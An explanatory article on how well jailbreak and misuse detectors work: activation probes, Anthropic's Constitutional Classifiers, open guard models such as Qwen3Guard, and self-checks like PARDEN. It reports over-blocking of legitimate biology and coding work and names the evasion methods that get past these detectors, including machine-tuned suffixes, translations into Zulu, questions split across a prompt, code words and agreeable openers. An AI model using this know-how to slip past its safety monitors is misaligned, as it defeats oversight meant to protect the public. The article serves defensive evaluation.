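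Both of those probes rely on the highest scores anywhere in the prompt, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain a misleadingly high one. If every token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off a probe, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would do so 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Averaging the scores of all tokens avoids this problem. One probe that did so flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 99% of attacks in long prompts because the harmless text diluted the signal.

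The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages scores over windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 1.2% of long ones, and it missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as requests to explain a historical data breach, which is nearly ten times its rate on short coding prompts.

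### What the detectors catch at 1%

After recalibrating on real users' prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues measured detection across twelve families of published attacks. They used two budgets, each a maximum share of harmless prompts that the detector could flag. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the four models.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at a 5% budget | Detection at a 1% budget |
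|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.521–0.595 | 12–25% | 9–17% |

At the 1% false-alarm budget, the linear probe on Llama-3 caught 41.6% of attacks on average, the most of any internal detector. MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962 on the same model, but caught only 17.4% of attacks at that budget.

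The table isn't a fair comparison of the designs, however. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe for three of the models, and they used a text-only adaptation of HiddenDetect, which its designers built for models that accept images.

### How an AUROC of 0.942 can go with 11.4% detection

SAA, one family of attacks, combines a fixed template with a machine-tuned suffix. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on these prompts but detected only 11.4% of them at the 5% false-alarm limit.

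At that AUROC, an SAA prompt scored on average above 94.2% of harmless prompts and below the other 5.8%. But the threshold was slightly higher, with only 5.4% of the harmless test prompts scoring above it. Most SAA prompts scored in a narrow band just below the threshold, so MTK missed them even though it ranked them above nearly all harmless prompts.

At a slightly lower threshold, MTK detected 100% of SAA prompts instead of 11.4%, while flagging 7.6% of harmless prompts. This added 11 false alarms among the 500 harmless prompts in the test. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with the same AUROC would have detected about 70% of the attacks at the original threshold.

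An operator could not use this fact to make the detector practical, because a 7.6% false alarm rate is far too high for a busy service. When false alarms were limited to 1%, MTK caught none of the SAA prompts on Llama-2.

SAA was an extreme case, but other families showed the same pattern. At the 5% false-alarm budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. Nine still did without SAA, usually because of harmful requests translated into Zulu.

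Some detectors failed for a different reason, because they ranked attacks as less suspicious than harmless prompts. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA was 0.09, so it nearly always gave the attack a lower score than a harmless prompt, and adjusting the threshold can't fix that. Windowed perplexity was the weakest detector overall, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models even at the 1% budget. It measures how unpredictable a stretch of text is, and SAA's machine-tuned suffixes are unusually unpredictable. A company could run it alongside an internal detector, although the combined false-alarm rate would be higher than that of either detector alone.

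### Persuasive and refined prompts

At the 5% false-alarm budget, MTK had higher detection rates on prompts that an attacking model had refined than on most of the persuasive prompts. The refined prompts came from two automated methods, PAIR and TAP, and the persuasive prompts were paraphrases by three different language models.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
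| Refined (PAIR) | 500 | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |
| Refined (TAP) | 50 | 80% | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Persuasive, by GPT-3.5 | 19 | 74% | 68% | 37% | 53% |
| Persuasive, by GPT-4 | 44 | 68% | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| Persuasive, by Llama-2 | 37 | 24% | 41% | 32% | 27% |

PAIR and TAP refined these prompts without a detector in place, so the rates don't measure how well MTK would do against an attacker who kept rewriting blocked prompts.

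Detection of persuasive attacks depended heavily on which model wrote the paraphrases. MTK missed most of Llama-2's paraphrases on every target model, even though its AUROC for them was between 0.845 and 0.922. The exact rates are unreliable because the samples are small (one prompt out of 19 changes the rate by about five percentage points). Still, all 12 results for persuasion were worse than the TAP result on the same target model, and they come from the looser of the two false-alarm budgets.

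### Catching one attack at the expense of others

A company that discovers its detector misses an attack like SAA could add examples of that attack to the detector's reference bank. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. They recalibrated the threshold each time and averaged the results over three banks.

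| Model | SAA detected: control bank | SAA detected: SAA-like bank | Other 11 families: control bank | Other 11 families: SAA-like bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 56% | 49% |
| Mistral | 36% | 32% | 42% | 10% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references closed the gap in detecting SAA but reduced detection of the other attacks by six or seven points. Detection on Llama-2 improved without a comparable loss. On Mistral, the new references didn't help with SAA and ruined detection of nearly all other attacks. A prompt's ranks depend on every reference in the bank, so new references also change the scores of harmless prompts and unrelated attacks. A company would have to retest the detector on all known attacks each time it added references.

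Even a random redraw of the bank can change the results. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across different banks, while the average AUROC barely changed. On Llama-2, the bank happened to contain three badly formatted entries that often landed near SAA prompts, and banks with more of these entries tended to have a higher AUROC for SAA. MTK's published random settings ranked first or second for average AUROC among about 50 that Tehabsim and colleagues tried on each model. They draw no conclusion about why, but a user who builds a new bank will probably get somewhat worse results.

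The exact percentages may not carry over to current commercial systems, because the four models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study also measured detection rather than harm, so a 40% detection rate doesn't mean that 60% of attacks did harm.

More focused training can also give much better results. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe specifically on exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, only about 1.4% of a collection of recorded jailbreak attempts succeeded. This result doesn't conflict with *Beyond AUROC*, because the probe read the model's reply as well as the prompt and had a narrower task than the detectors in that paper.

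Tests on larger and newer models still show that familiar data inflate a detector's score. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained linear probes on 18 collections of prompts, using models that included Gemma-3-27B and two versions of Qwen-3.5. The usual test holds back some prompts from each collection, so the probe has already learned from others like them. A stricter test holds back a whole collection. Pooled AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher on the usual test. Between 28% and 44% of the features with the most influence on the probes' outputs were shortcuts tied to particular collections. A probe can score well by recognising which collection a prompt came from, but this won't help it detect an attack from a new source.

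### What false alarms cost in production

Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier fired, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the system told the user about the switch. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

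If 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard and 1 in 10,000 was harmful, at most 1 in 500 triggered sessions could be harmful. Anthropic could tolerate this many false alarms partly because an answer from a weaker model inconveniences the user less than a refusal. It also judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

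Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After outside researchers reported a weakness, it added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

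Users noticed the excessive blocking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had become a running joke and that some sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the head of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that the blocks also kept several independent organisations from evaluating Fable 5 fully, because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

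On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the update that cut biology diversions by about 85% in its tests. The company added detailed descriptions of harmless uses to the classifier's rules, asked internal and external experts for comments, and produced new training data from the revised rules. Raising the classifier's threshold could have achieved a similar drop, but the classifier would then have missed more harmful requests.

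Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now get through far more often. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. But the 85% figure counts diversions, so it can't show whether the classifier now misses more attacks. By September, Axios was reporting that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

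The update did little for professional biologists. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist with a legitimate question experiences this as a false alarm, although the classifier is working as Anthropic intended. The text of a request can't show whether the person has a legitimate reason to ask, so Anthropic has begun to check who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

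## How well do classifiers that read prompts and replies work?

Fable 5's biology classifier learned from examples that Anthropic generated from a written policy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack the resulting classifiers.

### From a policy to a threshold

Anthropic calls the policy a constitution. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. It also has a long list of permitted subjects, such as the chemistry of fireworks and very basic information about chemical weapons. Without that list, a classifier could easily learn to flag chemistry in general.

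Sharma and colleagues then generated the examples with a version of Claude trained to help without ever refusing. The model wrote requests in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another program removed any refusals. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, to train the classifier on many versions of the same forbidden question. They also added harmless material from contractors.

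They used these examples to fine-tune, or further train, two language models, one to judge prompts and one to judge replies. The researchers then tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false alarms. For instance, the guarded system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer WildChat conversations than an unguarded model did.

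### Halting a reply partway

The classifier for replies gives a new score after every token, estimating the probability that the complete reply will be harmful based on the part written so far. If the threshold is 0.80 and the scores after five successive tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.85, the system sends the first four tokens to the user and stops at the fifth.

To train this classifier, Sharma and colleagues labelled each complete reply as harmful or harmless and penalised the score at every token for its distance from that label:

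penalty = −log *p* if the reply is harmful, or −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless

Here *p* is the score. A score of 0.85 gets a penalty of 0.16 if the reply is harmful and 1.90 if it is harmless. In use, only the highest score so far matters, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. The researchers therefore moved gradually during training from penalising each score to penalising the running maximum, which in the example is 0.02, 0.05, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.85.

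Labelling whole replies creates a difficulty. Two replies may open with the same innocent paragraph on the history of a chemical, after which one gives a recipe and the other doesn't. Training on both pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, although nothing in it is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this when they trained their linear probe, by giving each position a weight:

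*w* = exp(*z*/τ) / Σ exp(*z*/τ)

In this formula, *z* is the probe's raw score before it is converted to a probability, the sum covers all scored positions in the exchange, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ set to 1, as in the paper, a position with a raw score of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore penalises a confident false alarm heavily and is hardly affected by the innocent paragraph. The researchers also averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would be less likely to stop a reply.

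A classifier may flag a harmful reply only after the user has seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, cutting each blocked reply at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. In 1.17% of attempts, a language model judged that the visible part was already harmful. Software errors can also delay the cutoff. In an earlier test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a bug had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

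### Thousands of hours of attacks

In that earlier test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

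A language model graded each answer by comparing it with what a model without safeguards would give. When an answer needed similar detail to count, none of the 113 submitted reports answered more than five of the ten questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. When half the detail was enough, nine reports passed six questions, but none answered all ten. These figures may overstate the leaks, because the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading and many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

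However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could never have released it. Its success shows that a very strict classifier can stop determined people, which is much easier than stopping them while letting ordinary customers work.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the participants' prompts to see how much each part of the system reduced harmful answers. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. This rate was low probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate only to 14%. The prompt classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the reply classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

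For a second version, the researchers wrote a much longer list of harmless subjects, recalibrated the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. They tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts that asked forbidden questions about chemical weapons, some of them disguised in ways the researchers had kept out of the training data. Anthropic reported that 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers.

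This version was far more practical. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. At 10 million conversations a day, the invented service would see 38,000 extra refusals, compared with 4.4 million refusals by the prototype. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

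A fixed collection of prompts can't adapt to a defence, though, so Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers until the last two days, when four participants did. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

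The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have repaired a weakness or investigated people who kept triggering them. Even so, people can find a universal jailbreak within a week against a defence that stops over 95% of a fixed set of attacks.

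### Reading the prompt and reply together

The first Constitutional Classifiers read prompts and replies separately, and later tests showed what each classifier missed. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question in harmless-looking pieces through a long prompt. The prompt classifier may miss it, but the question often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put the pieces together in its reply. A reply can also look harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a reply about "food flavorings", where the prompt had made the phrase a code for dangerous chemicals.

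Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the reply, to close these gaps. Surprisingly, the existing prompt classifier worked well in this role without special training.

Attacks that disguise both the prompt and the reply also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but only 49% under one disguise and 32% under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get worse advice. However, the two disguises reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so someone may find a third that reduces it less.

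The exchange classifier needed more compute because it used a larger model to read replies. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute by checking in two stages. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of harm. The table compares four versions of Anthropic's system and gives the compute each uses relative to the version with separate classifiers. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

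| System | Relative cost | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model of 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

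When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, the final system combines its raw score with the classifier's:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe puts the probability of harm at 80% and the classifier puts it at 30%, the raw scores are 1.39 and −0.85. Their weighted average is 0.38, or a probability of about 59%. Averaging helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe and the classifier agreed less on how to rank jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, probably because the probe reads the guarded model's activations and the classifier reads only text. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

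The cost savings are clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks in the table. If the final system had been no better than separate classifiers, testers would have found between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The guarded model, some of the questions and the rewards also changed between tests.

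The results on universal jailbreaks show the same pattern. Testers found four against the separate classifiers that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail. These took 27 hours each on average. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against the final system in about 1,700 hours. They had also found none against the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the reward programme later succeeded, with much effort and automated tools. The final system could have a similar weakness that the paid testers missed.

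Anthropic says the final system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original. This figure comes from comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% found in 2025 using an earlier model and a small sample. The final system refused only about a third fewer harmless requests than the separate classifiers in the table, and both intermediate versions refused fewer than the final one.

### Guard models that anyone can download

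A company without Anthropic's resources can use an open guard model, a ready-made safety classifier whose weights are public. Meta's Llama Guard is an early example. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer family from Alibaba's Qwen team. The models cover 119 languages and dialects and come in three sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

The Qwen team trained its classifiers on 1.19 million examples covering subjects from violence and self-harm to copyright. Some examples come in pairs, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. The team also labelled answers from models that write out their reasoning, since the reasoning can contain unsafe steps even when the final reply is safe.

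Broad policies leave a lot of room for disagreement, so Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", besides safe and unsafe. To find controversial examples, its developers trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one model in each pair strict and the other lenient. They marked an example as controversial when the two disagreed. A company can run Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that treats controversial material as unsafe or a loose mode that lets it through.

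Developers usually compare guard models by their F1 score, which combines precision with recall (another name for the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives some of the Qwen team's results for English prompts, scored out of 100. The average covers seven collections, including ToxicChat and Aegis. The averages for Qwen3Guard's separate modes are calculated from the scores in the report.

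| Guard model | ToxicChat | Aegis | Average of seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 53.8 | 71.5 | 79.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.3 | 67.8 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 70.8 | 89.4 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 68.9 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 82.8 | 76.0 | 86.3 |

The report's headline average for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard is 90.0, but this counts only the better mode's score on each collection. A company can't choose modes that way with real traffic, because it doesn't know in advance which collection its users will resemble. With either mode fixed, the average drops to about 86, roughly level with WildGuard, an older open model. Qwen3Guard has a clearer lead on replies, where the 4-billion-parameter version averages 83.6 in strict mode alone, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard and 70.7 for Llama Guard 3.

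The classifier does 15 points better on Aegis in strict mode, but 14 points worse on ToxicChat. Its verdicts differ between the two modes only on controversial cases, so much of its apparent error is disagreement about what counts as unsafe.

These figures come from a developer comparing its own product with others. Later papers provide only a limited independent check. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), for example, copies the published scores of earlier systems instead of rerunning those systems. It also used Qwen3Guard to score possible continuations for the guard it introduces, which forecasts where an unfinished reply is heading.

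A high F1 score on a benchmark is also a poor guide to false alarms in production, where attacks are rare. A detector that catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 88 out of 100 if half the prompts are harmful, but below 2 if 1 in 10,000 is.

Several open guards can now check a reply as the model writes it. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that classifies each token, with what its team calls a modest loss of accuracy. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares it with other streaming guards and counts a text as unsafe if a guard triggers at any point. A deployed system would use the guards the same way, but long texts can then raise more false alarms, as they did with Google DeepMind's probes. *Predict, Don't React* uses a rule designed to ignore brief spikes.

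*PGuard* (2026), a guard for models that accept both images and text, sets separate thresholds for prompts and replies, and for text with and without images. To save computation, it can report a score every few tokens instead of at every token. It can also pass flagged material to a slower guard that reasons about the case, much like Anthropic's two-stage system. Open models have so far adopted most of the design of the commercial ones, but a benchmark of labelled texts doesn't test them against people who spend weeks trying to get past them.

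### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, provided a public test of what happens when someone does get past the safeguards. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had the same abilities but much stronger safeguards.

Within days, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got past those safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the method apparently yielded information useful for cyberattacks and that Anthropic did not immediately fix the weakness and disable access. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time,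 so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

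Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but an outside expert largely agreed with it. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the government's report unpaid at Anthropic's request. She said that the prompts worked because they were requests for defensive work, and that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to do such work without making it worse at fixing bugs.

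The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Miami Herald, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already tested and approved the new safeguards.

The 99% figure measures a repair to one known weakness. If attackers know 20 techniques that each get past a classifier 10% of the time, cutting the rate for one technique to 1% lowers the average only to 9.55%, and an attacker can switch to any of the other 19. A classifier trained on one technique may also catch its close relatives, but the figure doesn't measure this. A repair can also weaken a detector elsewhere, as it did for MTK on three of four models when Tehabsim and colleagues added SAA-like references.

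Testing a classifier on techniques left out of its training, as Sharma and colleagues did, gives better evidence about future attacks, as does a long search by people free to try anything. Before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic ran a reward programme that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic concluded in the model's system card that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". These results are better evidence about other techniques than the 99% figure, even though they predate the new classifier.

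The figure also doesn't measure how much harm the repair prevented. If weaker models could already do the same work, blocking it in Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, while programmers got more false alarms. Because of the dispute, Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to judge such findings. Its proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic has also invited security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

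### Why a narrow harm is easier to guard

A narrow scope makes a classifier's task much simpler. Anthropic's chemical-weapons policy from 2025, for example, lets through requests on subjects such as counterfeiting money, hacking into hospitals and making a bomb. The model's own training and other checks have to handle those requests, so the classifier has only one boundary to learn.

Few harmless requests come near that boundary. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of the harmless requests close to its boundary and none elsewhere. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.01% if 1 harmless request in 1,000 is that close, and 1% if 1 in 10 is. Few people have a harmless reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, but programmers routinely ask models to find bugs, so an equally accurate classifier for cyberattacks will interrupt far more legitimate work.

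Making a weapon takes many steps, which also helps the defender. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a novice succeeds at a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on the best participant in the prototype test, they assume that an attacker gets full answers to 60% of questions and half-detailed answers to the rest. The average chance of success per step is then 77%. The chance of completing a ten-step process is about 7%, compared with about 60% if the attacker got full answers to every question.

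The researchers stress that this is only an illustration. Real steps depend on one another, and a novice who fails can ask again. The illustration also applies only to long processes, whereas a criminal might need just one working exploit for a widely used program.

Broad policies are also harder to write down. Qwen3Guard's "unethical acts" category includes insults, stereotypes and extremism, and people disagree about many of these even when they can read the full text. A list of controlled chemicals leaves much less room for disagreement.

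A company can't always choose a narrow scope. Anthropic long blocked only a small set of questions related to biological weapons. By the time it released Fable 5, it was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because the model could do more real laboratory science. Anthropic points out that researchers making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so a classifier that blocks all work on growing dangerous pathogens will also block vaccine research.

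The broad classifiers that Fable 5 had at launch were therefore bound to block a lot of ordinary science. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent testing on GPQA Diamond, the safeguards lowered the model's score from 93% to 56% and its rank from second to 94th.

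## Can a model tell that its own answer is harmful?

A self-check takes much less to set up than the classifiers around Fable 5, which needed a written policy and a great deal of generated training data. The operator asks the model that wrote an answer, or another copy of it, whether the answer is safe to show. Any company that can send a model a prompt can do this, even if it can't retrain the model or read its activations.

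### Why judging might be easier than refusing

A language model writes one token at a time and can't take a token back. Some jailbreaks exploit this by getting the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, such as "Sure, let me help". Text that begins by agreeing rarely goes on to refuse, so the model will probably continue with the forbidden answer. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, call this the auto-regressive trap. A model that judges a finished answer avoids the trap because it reads the whole answer before it writes anything. The answer may also reveal what was hidden in the request.

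The judge also has a different task from the model. If a user asks for a scene in which a chemist explains her work, the model has to decide how to write it, while the judge only has to decide whether the text contains usable instructions for making a poison. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, a blog post on tests of such monitors, reports that leading models lack "metacognitive coherence": they can recognise a request as harmful when asked about it, yet comply when given it directly. The post suggests that simple additions around such a model could make detection considerably more robust, because the model already has much of the ability needed.

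A self-check might still fail for two reasons. First, the judge is a copy of the model that answered, with the same weights, so it has the same gaps in knowledge. If the model doesn't know that a certain mixture is dangerous, it may write the recipe and then approve it. Second, the judge may read the same manipulative context. If a user persuaded the model to answer by claiming to be a hospital toxicologist, the judge may approve the answer for the same reason.

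The effect of these shared weaknesses is easy to calculate:

attack success rate = *a* × *m*

Here *a* is the share of attacks that the model answers, and *m* is the share of those harmful answers that the judge misses. Suppose a model answers 20% of attacks and its judge misses 10% of harmful texts in general. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, 2% of attacks would succeed. But the judge receives only answers to attacks that have already worked on the same weights. If it misses half of those answers, 10% of attacks succeed. A self-check's accuracy on ordinary harmful text is therefore a poor guide to its value against jailbreaks.

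### What to ask, and what to show the judge

The simplest self-check is to show the model its finished answer in a new prompt and ask whether the content is harmful. Leaving out the user's original prompt keeps the attacker's arguments out of the check.

Zhang, Zhang and Foerster thought that the models of the time were poorly suited to answering this question. Safety training had taught those models to refuse harmful requests, but not to label texts as harmful or harmless. When asked for a label, they often replied that they needed more context. Their method, PARDEN, instead asks the model to repeat its own answer. It shows the model a few examples of repetition, followed by the answer, and treats a refusal as a sign that the answer may be harmful.

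To tell a refusal from a copy, PARDEN uses BLEU, a score that researchers devised for comparing a machine translation with a human one. BLEU measures what share of the short runs of words in one text also occur in the other:

BLEU = *b* × exp(Σ *w* log *p*)

In this formula, *p* is the share of matching runs of a given length, *w* is the weight given to that length, and *b* is a penalty for a text that is too short. Suppose 90% of single words match, as do 80% of pairs, 70% of three-word runs and 60% of four-word runs. With equal weights and no penalty, the score is about 0.74, compared with 1 for a perfect copy.

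Copies of harmless answers scored 0.946 on average, while refusals typically scored between 0.2 and 0.6. The operator picks a threshold between the two groups. If the score is above it, the user gets the original answer, so small copying errors never reach the user. If the score is below it, the user gets the second text, which is normally the refusal. The model reads the whole answer but can stop after repeating a fixed number of tokens, which limits the compute needed to check a long answer.

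Zhang, Zhang and Foerster compared PARDEN with the earlier method of asking the model whether an answer is harmful. They used 552 harmless answers and 484 answers from successful jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B, which they had confirmed by hand. At a detection rate of 90%, the earlier method wrongly flagged 24.8% of harmless answers and PARDEN flagged 2.0%. AUROC barely reflected this improvement, rising only from 0.92 to 0.96. On Claude 2.1, PARDEN raised the detection rate from 69.2% to 90.0% and lowered the false-positive rate from 2.72% to 1.09%.

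This was a large improvement in 2024, but a 2% false-positive rate is still twenty times what Cunningham and colleagues allowed their classifiers. The harmless answers also came from a general collection of instructions. An explanation of how a historical poisoner worked would be a harder test, because a cautious model might refuse to repeat it.

SelfDefend, another design from 2024, checks the request instead of the answer. One instance of the model starts to answer the user while a second inspects the same request for a harmful part or a harmful purpose. If the second instance finds nothing, it writes only a word or so, so the user hardly has to wait. If it finds something, the system withholds the answer. Because the second instance is instructed to inspect the request, it can't be swayed by having already agreed to help. However, it reads everything the attacker wrote, and it never sees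 the answer, so it can't check whether the answer is harmful.

Self-reminders, a related technique, prevent harmful answers instead of checking for them. The system surrounds the user's prompt with instructions to respond responsibly, and the model then answers as usual. Because the model doesn't produce a verdict on its answer, the operator has no threshold to adjust and no flag to review later. The technique's advantage is that the reminder takes effect before the first token, when the model can still easily refuse.

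### Results on newer models

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 defences in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a review of attacks and defences for AI agents (systems that plan, use tools and keep memories). They tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, inside the same agent, and GPT-5-mini graded the replies. In the jailbreak tests, they ran nine published attacks on Llama only, using the same 50 harmful requests for each, and checked the grades by hand.

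They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. Many of these sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The table gives the results for Llama, with times averaged on XSTest.

| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Total response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.00% | 8.0% | 13.6 seconds |
| Self-evaluation | 17.78% | 5.2% | 14.4 seconds |
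| Self-reminder | 6.44% | 22.0% | 14.7 seconds |
| PARDEN | 5.33% | 17.6% | 123.3 seconds |

Self-evaluation roughly halved the number of successful attacks. If the attacks drew the same answers in both runs, the judge missed about 52% of the harmful ones. This is much worse than you would expect, given that the undefended Llama refused over 97% of plainly harmful requests on XSTest.

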